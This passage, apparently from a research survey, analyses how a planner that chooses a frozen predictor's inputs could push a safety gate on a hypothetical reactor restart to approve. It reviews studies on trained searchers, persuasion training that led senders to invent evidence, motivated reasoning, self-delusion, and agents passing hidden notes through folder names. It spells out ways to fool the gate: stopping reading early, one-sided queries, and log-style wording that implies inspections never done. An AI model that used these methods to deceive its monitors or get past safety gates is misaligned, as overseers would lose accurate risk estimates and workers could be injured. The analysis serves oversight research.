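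### Searchers trained for a frozen answering model

Developers already train policies to choose documents for frozen models, though mostly with rewards for correct answers. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, train a searcher with 7 billion weights as follows:

1. A search engine returns three documents for the original question, and the searcher selects the useful ones.
2. The searcher writes a new query, and the engine returns more documents.
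3. The searcher selects which of these to keep.
4. The searcher either stops or goes back to step 2.
5. The frozen model answers from the documents the searcher kept.

The reward is the frozen model's accuracy with these documents minus its accuracy with the top three results for the original question. Jiang and colleagues trained only on questions that the frozen model got wrong with those top three results. The subtracted accuracy was therefore always zero, and the searcher earned reward whenever the frozen model answered correctly with the new documents. They also removed yes/no questions, because their automatic check might have accepted "not true" as a match for "true".

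*AI-SearchPlanner* (Mei, Yang and Chen, 2025) uses a similar loop with a more complicated reward. Most of the reward depends on whether the frozen model answers correctly, and a correct answer counts for more if the model would have failed without the planner. Up to half a point comes from the frozen model's rating of how sensible the search was. An optional third part rewards using fewer turns and queries. The frozen model receives the planner's whole search record, including its reasoning, not just the documents it kept.

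The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six sets of factual questions for *s3* and seven for *AI-SearchPlanner*. Plain search means searching once with the original question.

| Source | Frozen answering model | Plain search | Trained searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | 48.5 | 56.1 |
| | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 50.6 | 57.6 |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 58.9 |
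| Mei and colleagues | Qwen3 (32 billion), used in training | 53.9 | 59.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 45.7 | 55.4 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5 | 61.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.0 | 64.8 |

Jiang and colleagues needed only 2,400 questions to train their searcher. The planner that Mei and colleagues trained with one frozen model also improved the answers of three others, which suggests that it learned to find useful documents rather than learning one model's quirks. But on one set of multi-step questions, the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 did worse with the trained planner, answering 56.8% correctly compared with 64.8% without search.

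As with the trained prompt writers, the loop would work just as well if the reward counted approved restarts instead of correct answers. The frozen model's rating of the search is already a riskier kind of reward, because the model reads the planner's own account of its work when judging it.

### Queries, documents and the decision to stop

The query is one of three choices a searcher makes that can steer the predictor, and each leaves different traces. It determines what the searcher can find. A planner that searches for "seal in good condition" may find only favourable reports, and it can then pass all of them to the predictor. Someone who checks only for discarded documents would see nothing wrong, so they would need to check the queries too.

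In the ten-report example, the policy selects documents after the search. In *s3*, the frozen model receives only the documents the searcher kept and no information about those it dropped. In *AI-SearchPlanner*, the planner passes on the full record, so the frozen model could in principle detect an unfavourable report that the planner left out of its reasoning.

Choosing when to stop reading is subtler, because it can raise approvals without making the predictions wrong on average. Suppose the gate lets the pump run if the seal's predicted chance of lasting is at least 80%, which requires two more favourable reports than unfavourable ones. The planner reads the ten reports in random order, passes on every report it has read, and stops as soon as the estimate reaches 80%. If half of all seals last, this gets 54% of pumps approved, compared with 43% if the planner always read all ten reports.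 The seal lasts in exactly 80% of the pumps approved by early stopping, as predicted. Like the prosecutor, the planner gains by controlling how much anyone finds out.

Rewarding a searcher for brevity could strengthen this tendency. A planner rewarded for both approval and brevity would have an incentive to stop after a favourable first page and keep searching after an unfavourable one. In Mei and colleagues' cost term, one turn with one query earns 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, and five turns with ten queries earn 0, before the term is multiplied by a weight that the developer sets. That weight was zero for the results in the table.

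### Policies rewarded for convincing a model

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) ran the closest experiment to the ten-report example in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*. They built agents that tried to make a question-answering model choose an assigned answer, using only sentences quoted from a passage. The questions came from English exams for Chinese students, and teachers had designed the wrong options to be plausible. Some agents tried every sentence on the model and kept the one that worked best, while others learned to predict which sentence would work.

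The researchers then showed people one true sentence chosen from the passage instead of the whole passage. When the assigned answer was wrong, people chose it 15.8% of the time with no sentence and 31.1% of the time with a sentence chosen by the best learned agent. When the assigned answer was right, the share rose from 52.5% to 74.6%. The selected sentences also swayed judge models that the agents had not optimised against.

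Selecting evidence can steer the predictor towards an answer only if the available text contains some support for that answer. In early tests on a different set of questions, many of which had only one plausible answer in the passage, Perez and colleagues found that agents could convince the judge only of the correct answer. A planner with an archive full of unfavourable reports would have the same problem, unless it could write its own evidence.

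Newer experiments let the policy write freely. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a sender with 3 billion weights to move a receiver with 8 billion fixed weights towards a given opinion. The reward depended on the receiver's final position on a seven-point scale, not on the accuracy of the sender's message. Over three rounds of conversation, training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also raised the shifts for two receivers the sender had never trained against, from 1.34 to 1.67 and from 0.80 to 0.86. These gains are small, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 moved the original receiver by 1.27 points with no such training.

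Better feedback makes the training more effective. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a persuader during the conversation by probing the receiver's belief, instead of waiting for the final outcome. Its persuaders substantially outperformed those trained on outcomes alone and also worked on unfamiliar receivers. A planner that can ask a predictor for an estimate after every document gets much the same feedback. Training against varied decision-makers also helps. Cheng and colleagues found that small senders trained against several kinds of decision-maker shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than senders trained only against Bayesian decision-makers.

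### From selecting evidence to inventing it

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies what a sender learns to write under such a reward. The study used 1,221 games from the Old Bailey records, each with a fixed list of evidence. The sender, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion weights, argued for conviction over three turns and was supposed to use only the listed items. The receiver, a fixed Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, reported its probability of conviction after each turn. The sender's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

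In this study, misalignment means using any of 11 strategies from a list of 42. Four distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven pressure the receiver, for example by making threats, impersonating an authority, or directly telling it to change its belief. False information means a factual claim that nothing in the evidence list supports, whereas misrepresentation distorts an item on the list.

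The senders trained for 100 steps against a receiver whose initial estimate of the chance of conviction was 10%. Over that training, the average amount by which they raised the estimate grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller sender and from 37 to 86 for the larger. The number of different misaligned strategies per game grew by more than 25%, and the number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing a man amid rumours of a ghost, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The senders also invented more claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, although they had not been trained on either task.

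Misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief, though honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with them. The reward did not depend on whether the method was honest, so training could reinforce any method that worked. Some of the invention was unintentional. When Wei and colleagues asked the senders whether invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of the same claims than earlier versions did.

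They tried three kinds of remedy:

- **Instructions and honest examples.** Describing the acceptable and unacceptable strategies, and first training the sender on clean arguments, reduced misaligned strategies at the start. Under the same reward, the senders soon went back to them. Some senders' reasoning correctly identified a strategy as forbidden just before the sender used it.
- **Training to recognise inventions.** Senders became nearly perfect at spotting unsupported claims and used almost as many misaligned strategies as before.
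- **A penalty in the reward.** Subtracting 0.3 for each misaligned strategy cut their number by 57% for the smaller sender and 55% for the larger. Starting from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini improved this to 72% and 61%.

The penalty made the senders less persuasive. Without the clean examples, the shift in belief grew by only 26% to 27% during training, compared with at least 75% under the unpenalised reward. The penalty also reduced pressure more than distortion, although distortion matters more for a predictor that needs accurate evidence. The model that assigned the penalties also counted the strategies afterwards, so part of the drop may come from senders learning to use strategies it doesn't detect.

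For the plant, this is a strong reason to pass documents to the predictor word for word. A planner that can only select documents can still mislead the predictor, but only with what is already in the archive. If it summarises the reports instead, it can add findings that no inspector made, and rewarding it for approval would probably train it to do so.

### Selective search without training to persuade

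A searcher can also deliver one-sided evidence without being rewarded for it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents and a known answer. The agents had a limited number of steps to search by keyword, open documents and answer. The researchers changed only the starting conditions.

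One test of ten models looked for anchoring, an excessive influence of whatever comes first. The first page of search results always held the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Putting the wrong document above the right one raised the share of agents adopting the wrong answer by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the researchers instead gave the models all the evidence in full, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. Searching makes a difference because a model may not open the right document. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those trials, but it did in 43% of the other 142.

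Another test measured the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with a failing approach because of the work already done. The researchers gave the agents a record of ten search steps that led nowhere, or an equally long record of neutral steps. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of trials after the neutral record and in 23.5% after the failed one. Most other models showed a much smaller effect, between 4 and 17 percentage points. Describing the work as someone else's made no detectable difference.

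In a test for confirmation bias, the user added a wrong guess to the question and asked the agent to check it. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) were unaffected. The table shows the six models whose accuracy fell and where they lost the evidence against the guess. The first three columns of figures show falls in percentage points from trials with no guess.

| Model | Correct answers | Counter-evidence in search results | Counter-evidence opened | Kept the wrong guess after opening it |
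|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

The two GPT models mostly failed because their queries stopped retrieving the opposing documents. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved those documents but didn't open them. The other three models generally opened them but sometimes kept the wrong guess anyway. If these agents had been gathering documents for a separate predictor, the GPT models' queries and Qwen3-Next's choices about which documents to open would have kept the counter-evidence from reaching it.

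The search tool may have caused some of this. An agent that types the guessed name into a keyword search will get documents containing that name, whether or not the agent favours the guess. The agents may also have trusted the user or tried to please them. But a planner that starts with the idea that a seal is sound would search under similar conditions, and either cause would leave the predictor with lopsided evidence.

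An instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer helped some models. It raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points, and the model opened the opposing documents more often by almost the same amount. GLM-5 gained 30 points but opened hardly any more of the opposing documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened them in 7% more of its trials but became 10.5 points less accurate.

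## Reasoning traces that the predictor takes as evidence

A planner that chooses the predictor's documents may also write the reasoning that goes with them. Language models often answer better after writing out intermediate steps, and a developer can have one model write the steps and another give the answer. At the chemical plant, the planner would write the reasoning trace, and the frozen predictor would read it and return a probability.

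Part of such a trace may be computation. Suppose the inspection file lists 12 seals, each with a 0.5% chance of failing, and the planner calculates that the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.995^{12}$, or 5.8%. This saves the predictor some arithmetic but adds no information about the plant. Other parts may be testimony. If the planner writes that the night crew looked at the seals and found them sound, the predictor's only evidence for this is the planner's statement. The predictor believes this testimony if its probabilities shift as they would if the statement were true.

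The same sentence can play either role, depending on the reader. If the predictor doesn't redo the arithmetic, a wrong result of 2.8% misleads it just as a false report about the night crew would.

### What readers take from another model's trace

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tried to separate the two roles. Three models wrote reasoning traces, and four weaker models read progressively longer openings of each one. The readers either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning first. In 94.5% of cases on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, readers that had to answer at once became correct only after the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning first, they became correct before that point in 88% of cases.

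The same traces therefore worked mostly as testimony for readers that had to answer immediately, and more as computation for the others. The 88% overstates how much the trace helped, because the readers could solve 16% to 46% of the problems without it. Both figures cover only problems that the writer got right, so they don't show how readers treat a wrong trace.

*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) tested wrong traces. Four models each wrote a correct trace, then rewrote it with one fatal error and no final answer. Seven reader models, with 2 to 70 billion weights, answered each question with and without the corrupted trace. With the trace, they missed 49% of the school mathematics questions (GSM8K) and 28% of the science questions that they had answered correctly without it. The trace contained no final answer to copy, so the readers must have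 followed the faulty steps or made other mistakes after reading them.

These figures probably exaggerate how easily a predictor would be misled. The prompt told the models reading the traces to use the logic provided, and human raters found many of the corrupted traces incoherent. Which model wrote the traces also mattered more than which model read them. On GSM8K, corrupted traces from Phi-4 Reasoning overturned 77% of correct answers, while those from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model overturned only 15%.

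A more capable model isn't necessarily better at recovering from irrelevant reasoning. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted the reasoning of 15 models with text from an unrelated problem. The models recovered in 74.9% of cases on average, on mathematics problems that all of them solved every time without the interruption. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at mathematics, recovered in only 33% of cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98%.

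In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added a single sentence to an agent's unfinished reasoning, asserting that the agent's second-choice action was correct. This moved the agent towards that action, mainly because of the assertion rather than the extra text. The effect was weaker late in the trace.

A model can also use a statement that it internally represents as false. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the model used such a fact, it almost always cited the prompt. Its activations also pointed to words such as "false" and "wrong" far more than when the prompt contained no fact. On simple questions, it used the fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. Fine-tuning on documents about 10,000 other false facts raised this to 86%.

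How much a model trusts supplied text therefore depends on its training, and freezing a predictor fixes that level of trust. But a safety gate uses only the number the predictor returns. If the predictor accepts the night crew's inspection for the sake of the answer and returns 3%, the restart goes ahead regardless of what the predictor's activations show.

### Mistaking a choice for evidence

Text can also work as testimony without making any claim about the world. If someone who has looked inside two boxes says "I open the left box", a listener learns something about what that box contains. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use this situation in *Shaking the foundations* to explain an error they call self-delusion.

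There are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and each is equally likely to hold the prize. In the original example, a model learns from an expert who always opens the right box. The argument also works for less reliable people. Suppose they usually knew where the prize was and chose the right box 90% of the time, and the model learned from records of their choices that don't include what they knew beforehand.

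Let $\Theta$ be the box with the prize and $A$ the box that someone opens. When the model reads that a person opens the left box, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\Theta = L \mid A = L) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

This is correct for the people in the records. Now suppose a policy that has no idea where the prize is writes "I open the left box". It would write this with the same probability $q$ wherever the prize was, so the correct calculation is

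$$P(\Theta = L \mid \mathrm{do}(A = L)) = \frac{q \times 0.5}{q \times 0.5 + q \times 0.5} = 0.5.$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(A = L)$ marks an intervention, in which something outside the usual chain of causes sets the value of $A$. A model that treats the policy's sentence as an ordinary observation returns 0.9, a steering bias of 40 percentage points. It would also have returned 0.9 for the right box if the policy had named that one.

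The two answers differ because of the hidden variable $\Theta$. The location of the prize influenced which box the people chose, so their choice was evidence of the location. The location has no influence on the policy's choice. If the model could see where the prize was, both calculations would give the same answer.

In the original account, one model both writes the sentence and reads it. The argument applies equally when a separate policy writes the sentence and a frozen predictor reads it, because the predictor learned what such sentences indicate from people who had reasons for writing them. The answer of 0.5 is correct only if the policy has no information that the predictor lacks. If the plant's planner has a gauge reading that the predictor lacks, the planner's choice may carry real information, and ignoring the choice would discard that information.

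The error can grow when a model makes repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambler with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Losing on it multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Each time the model tries a machine and loses, the combined effect is to double those odds.

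In two of three sample runs, the model settled on a wrong machine. In one of those two, it chose the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the model treated its past choices as interventions, it mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Language models learn from text whose writers knew things they left out, so the same error can affect how a model reads text that it or another model generated. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the text reveals the hidden information, and more when the text is ambiguous. A predictor with full gauge readings should therefore rely less on the planner's choices.

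### When the hidden variable is the agent

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study this error in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* and call it auto-suggestive delusion. In their example, a language model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. It then treats its own guess as if it came from someone who knew who the author was, and continues as though Maxwell wrote the paper.

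Douglas and colleagues measured the effect in a game with a padlock that has 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten were always the same, but those of the last five changed from game to game. A small model was trained on experts who knew the whole code, so it learned to treat any switch that had been flipped as correctly set. When the model played, it didn't have the last five settings but still predicted that the lock would open. They then trained it on its own games, with failures marked as failures, and a measure of the gap between its predictions and reality fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed (16.3% before and 17.1% after), so the training had mainly corrected its predictions.

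Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden variable is the agent who will make the later moves. In their card game, a player picks diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who pick at random. In eight typical games, one has three diamonds and wins, and four start with hearts. Two of those four win, so two thirds of the winning games start with hearts.

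If a developer asked this model to play as a winner would, its first card would be a heart two times out of three. This is a mistake, because after a first diamond the same model would keep playing diamonds and win every time. The model chooses its first card as if one of the random players would finish the game.

A frozen predictor could make the same mistake about risk. Suppose a restart is safe only if someone vents the reactor ten minutes later. A predictor that learned from both careful and careless operators would overestimate the risk for a planner that always vents and underestimate it for a careless planner that writes like a careful operator.

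A larger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't fix either error, because the model already predicts its training data correctly. Retraining on the model's own actions and their results does help, but a frozen predictor can't be corrected this way. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining on successful attempts leads to an optimal policy in a simplified setting. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when playing first from 0.71 to 0.83.

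### Steering without a false statement

A policy could exploit these errors by writing as someone would for whom the convenient fact held. Suppose 8% of proposed restarts involve a hidden fault. The predictor learned from logs by operators who always inspected the reactor before writing. If they found nothing wrong, 90% of their entries went straight to the production schedule. If they found a fault, only 10% did. After an entry that goes straight to the schedule, the chance of a fault is

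$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.1}{0.08 \times 0.1 + 0.92 \times 0.9} \approx 0.01.$$

The planner hasn't inspected anything, but it writes "Restart at 14:00, then raise output to 80%". This accurately describes its plan and makes no claim about the reactor's condition. If the predictor treats it as an operator's entry, its estimate falls from 8% to about 1%, and the gate opens. Checking every sentence against the plant's records would reveal no error.

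As with the three wordings of the restart question, training could favour this style without the planner understanding why it works. The trick would be much less effective if the predictor's input included the results of a real inspection.

No published experiment appears to show a policy learning to do this. The senders that Wei and colleagues trained to persuade a fixed receiver come closest, but they relied heavily on invented evidence, and they wrote arguments rather than reasoning for the receiver to continue. The smaller sender invented evidence in 73% of test games after training against a receiver that started at even odds, and in nearly all of them after training against one that started at 10%. Stating falsehoods may be easier to learn than the subtler method when nothing penalises them. A penalty that catches only false statements could push a policy toward that method, though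 nobody seems to have tested this.

Wei and colleagues report a result that resembles self-delusion. The senders accepted more of their invented claims as true after the conversation leading up to the claim was replayed than when they saw only the case background and the evidence. Their own earlier text may have caused the difference, but so could the pressure of playing a prosecutor.

### Training one model to write for another

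Several experiments from 2026 have trained a model to write reasoning that a frozen model then uses. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes the reasoning for a mathematics or programming problem, and a frozen executor produces the answer or the program. The planner's reward is

$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,Q\,u.$$

$V$ is the score for the executor's answer, $Q$ is a reward model's rating of the reasoning from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without it. Suppose a trace rated 0.8 raises the success rate from 25% to 75% and the answer is right. The planner's reward is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. If a trace with the same rating lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points and the answer is wrong, the reward is −0.1.

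The table gives the executor's accuracy in per cent, averaged over four tests in each subject. The executor came from the same model family as the planner.

| Model family | Subject | Untrained planner | Trained on correct answers only | Trained on the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | Mathematics | 46.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| | Programming | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Mathematics | 12.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
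| | Programming | 25.8 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | Mathematics | 71.2 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| | Programming | 64.7 | 65.9 | 68.3 |

The large gain for Qwen2.5 in mathematics shows that training can make traces influence a frozen model much more. This influence was towards the truth because a program checked the answers. The accuracy figures don't show how much of the gain came from useful steps and how much from the planner working out the answer and giving it to the model. If $V$ and $u$ measured approved restarts instead, the rating $Q$ would be the only part of the reward that depended on good reasoning.

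*Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for agents in environments with unstated rules. A trainable "thinker" writes thoughts, and a fixed actor uses them to carry out the task. The thinker is rewarded when the actor succeeds, which also favours helpful traces.

Rewarding a model for correct answers can make its traces more influential without making them more helpful to the reader. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) trained two small models on medical calculations, had another model remove any stated answers from their traces, and gave the traces to five other models to read. Training the first, a distilled DeepSeek model, raised the readers' agreement with one another from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 29%. Training the second, a Llama model, raised agreement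 from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%.

Neither writer's training rewarded it for influencing readers, and the five readers took no part in that training. The DeepSeek result shows that when several predictors have read the same trace, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Reasoning towards a conclusion already chosen

Training can also make a model's reasoning one-sided when no reward depends on the reasoning. In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, a person starts from a desired conclusion, overstates the reasons for it and understates the reasons against it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, October 2025) used reinforcement learning to produce motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

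They trained models in five settings. In one, the model earned reward for complying with harmful requests. In two others, it chose between a safe option and a risky one, and was rewarded for always recommending the safe one in the first setting and the risky one in the second. The last two rewarded a preference for either an immediate payoff or a larger, later one. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward depended only on what the model did or recommended.

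Howe and Carroll then gave each model a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of what the model had learned. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs was told to favour long-term benefit. In one case, such a model still chose the immediate payoff and argued that it might not need the money in a year.

The researchers used a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to judge whether reasoning was genuine or motivated. It read the constitution, the request and the reasoning, checked for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements, and scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One researcher also scored 50 examples from one setting. The two scores were identical for 27 of them and within one point for 46.

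As training progressed, the share of fully genuine reasoning fell in all five settings and motivated reasoning became more common. The fall closely tracked the decline in answers that followed the constitution. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a judge that knows the constitution may mark down any reasoning that ends in a violation. Each test set also had only about 60 examples, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

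The main prompt may also have encouraged the effect, since it had the models judge the right answer before working through the principles. With a stricter prompt without this step, the models followed the constitution more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased.

Motivated reasoning differs from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written trace doesn't match the process that produced the answer. A model can accurately record a biased process, so checking that a trace is faithful wouldn't show that it is fair. Howe and Carroll suggest looking at internal activations as well. They also found that a small monitoring model approved more and more violations after reading the reasoning, even though it caught them when it saw only the answer.

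In this study, the model that wrote the traces was being trained, and the same weights produced both the reasoning and the answer. Reward can't teach a frozen predictor to favour a conclusion, so the predictor shouldn't develop motivated reasoning of its own as the policy trains. But the effect on the writer carries over. A planner rewarded for approved restarts could learn to write one-sided reasoning even if nobody scored its traces, and the frozen predictor would then read that reasoning.

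The monitoring model is the closest thing in the study to a frozen predictor, since its weights didn't change either. But it judged whether an answer followed a set of principles, not how likely an injury was, and training didn't reward the other models for convincing it. A planner rewarded only when the predictor's estimate fell below 5% would have a more direct incentive to write convincing traces. On the other hand, the tasks in the study didn't require reasoning, and Howe and Carroll leave open whether motivated reasoning would be less common on problems that do, such as a complicated risk calculation.

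## What freezing the weights protects and what it leaves open

A policy that chooses a predictor's inputs gets around much of the purpose of parameter insulation, even though the weights stay frozen. A safety gate depends on how accurate the predictor is on the inputs the policy actually sends, and freezing the weights doesn't protect that accuracy.

For one situation $s$, let $x_0$ be a neutral question that someone fixed in advance, with evidence the policy didn't choose. The steering bias then splits into two parts:

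$$b_s(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[p_\phi(y \mid x)\big] - p_\phi(y \mid x_0)}_{\text{the policy's share}} \;+\; \underbrace{p_\phi(y \mid x_0) - P(y \mid F_s)}_{\text{the predictor's own error}}.$$

Training the policy changes only the policy's share of the total bias. Suppose the neutral question about the restart returns 7% when the true risk is 5.5%. The predictor's own error stays at plus 1.5 percentage points however long the policy trains. Once the policy settles on the wording that returns 4%, its share is minus 3 points and the total bias is minus 1.5 points.

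### What the frozen weights still guarantee

The same input gives the same probabilities before and after the policy's training, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Reward also can't overwrite what the predictor has learned, which is the damage Byrnes and Demski wanted to prevent by separating the two parts. If the predictor had learned that low coolant flow makes a restart dangerous, it still has that knowledge after the planner stops mentioning coolant, and an engineer who asks the neutral question still gets 7%.

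A steering prompt's effect is equivalent to a rank-one change to a layer's weights, and it ends when someone clears the context. But clearing the context doesn't remove notes that the policy keeps elsewhere. Sayana and colleagues' prompt writer stored successful prompts in a memory. A planner could write "restarts of reactor 2 are routine" in a maintenance log, and if the neutral question takes its evidence from that log, the answer to that question could change too.

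Agents have already used such a channel. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in which agents that were supposed to work independently left notes for one another in a shared package-installation service. When the service stopped working, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. The agents then resumed communicating by writing messages in folder names.

Freezing the weights preserves the predictor's mistakes along with its knowledge. If a wording misleads the predictor on one restart, it will do so whenever the same input comes up again, until someone replaces the predictor or blocks the wording.

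### Shared, frozen and updated predictors

Developers can let a predictor share weights with the policy instead of freezing it. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains a single language model by reward and also, on the same recorded episodes, to predict what the agent will observe next. The combined training beat strong reinforcement learning baselines on three agent tasks. But reward now changes the weights that make the predictions, and only the prediction training pushes those predictions towards accuracy.

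Developers can also keep the predictor separate and update it only on its prediction errors. The world model in WM-PPO learns this way from the steps the policy carries out.

| | Shared weights | Frozen predictor | Updated on prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* | The model that RLPE's policy writes prompts for | WM-PPO, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues |
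| What changes the predictor's weights | Reward and prediction error | Nothing | Prediction error |
| How reward can still affect predictions | Through the weights and the inputs | Through the inputs | Through the inputs and the choice of training data |
| Answer to a neutral question | Can drift towards what earns reward | Stays the same | Changes as new data arrive |
| An error that the policy exploits | Reward may reinforce it | Stays | Shrinks if real outcomes expose it |

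When the predictor learns from prediction error alone, the policy still chooses much of its training data, because the predictor only learns the results of actions that are carried out. In a preliminary test, Gao, Zhang and colleagues also carried out actions the policy had not chosen, which supplied 44% of the test world model's training data. WM-PPO's own world model gets no such data. Even with this extra data, the test model exactly predicted only 26% of the observations that revealed objects the agent had not yet seen, compared with 99.7% of those that followed from what it had seen.

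At the plant, the gate blocks restarts with high estimates, so there is no outcome to show whether those estimates were too high. Restarts with low estimates go ahead, which tests those estimates. Updating can therefore correct the underestimates that favour the planner, but only after people have been injured. If the predicted risk is 4% and the true risk is 5.5%, it takes about 700 restarts for the excess injuries to reach two standard deviations, with 38 or 39 injuries instead of the predicted 28. By then the planner may be using a different wording.

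Still, unlike an updated predictor, a frozen one can't learn that a remark about the crew's good record is uninformative when this planner makes it. Its predictions can also become less accurate as the policy improves, as the WM-PPO run with a fixed world model showed.

### What the policy gains from a wrong prediction

Whether a policy has a reason to mislead its predictor depends on how the prediction affects the policy's reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyze such incentives using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a quantity as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that quantity, to the reward. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

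*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an incentive to control something from an incentive to get better information about it. Its example is a system that tries to improve a person's fitness by recommending how much they should eat, based on a step counter. The system would benefit if the person exercised more, because exercise improves fitness directly. It would benefit from a change to the step counter only if the count became more accurate, because the count affects fitness only through the system's recommendation.

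When a policy is rewarded for the prediction itself, any input that improves the predicted score increases its reward. *Agent Incentives* includes such a system, which recommends posts to users. To remove its incentive to manipulate users' opinions, Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, instead of for real clicks. The system then has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, which is intended because it leads to suitable posts. But if the system could also write the descriptions that the click model takes as input, the same reward would favour false descriptions.

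Suppose the planner is rewarded for real outcomes, may restart the reactor whenever it likes, and uses the prediction only to decide whether to do so. A restart adds 1 to its reward and an injury subtracts 20, so a restart with injury risk $p$ is worth $1 - 20p$ on average, and the planner should restart only when the risk is below 5%. If it words its question in a way that produces an estimate of 4% when the risk is 5.5%, it restarts and loses 0.1 on average. Training therefore favours wordings that produce accurate answers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar point about agents that could corrupt the observations their reward depends on. An agent that needs those observations for its own decisions has a reason to keep them informative, but this reason disappears if the agent and the reward function use separate observations.

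**Reward for real outcomes, with a prediction deciding what is allowed.** Now suppose that an injury costs the planner only 5. A restart is worth $1 - 5p$, which is positive for any risk below 20%, but the gate blocks everything at 5% or above. For every restart with a true risk between 5% and 20%, the planner gains from a falsely low estimate. In general, if an injury costs $c$ and the gate's limit is $t$, the planner gains whenever

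$$t < p < \frac{1}{c}.$$

With a penalty of 20 this range would be empty, but a planner using the true risks would then never propose a restart that the gate needed to stop. A gate is useful where it blocks something the planner's reward favours, and in those cases a wrong prediction would increase the planner's reward. The planner can also mislead the gate and still get accurate information, since it can read the gauges itself or ask one question for its own use and send the gate another.

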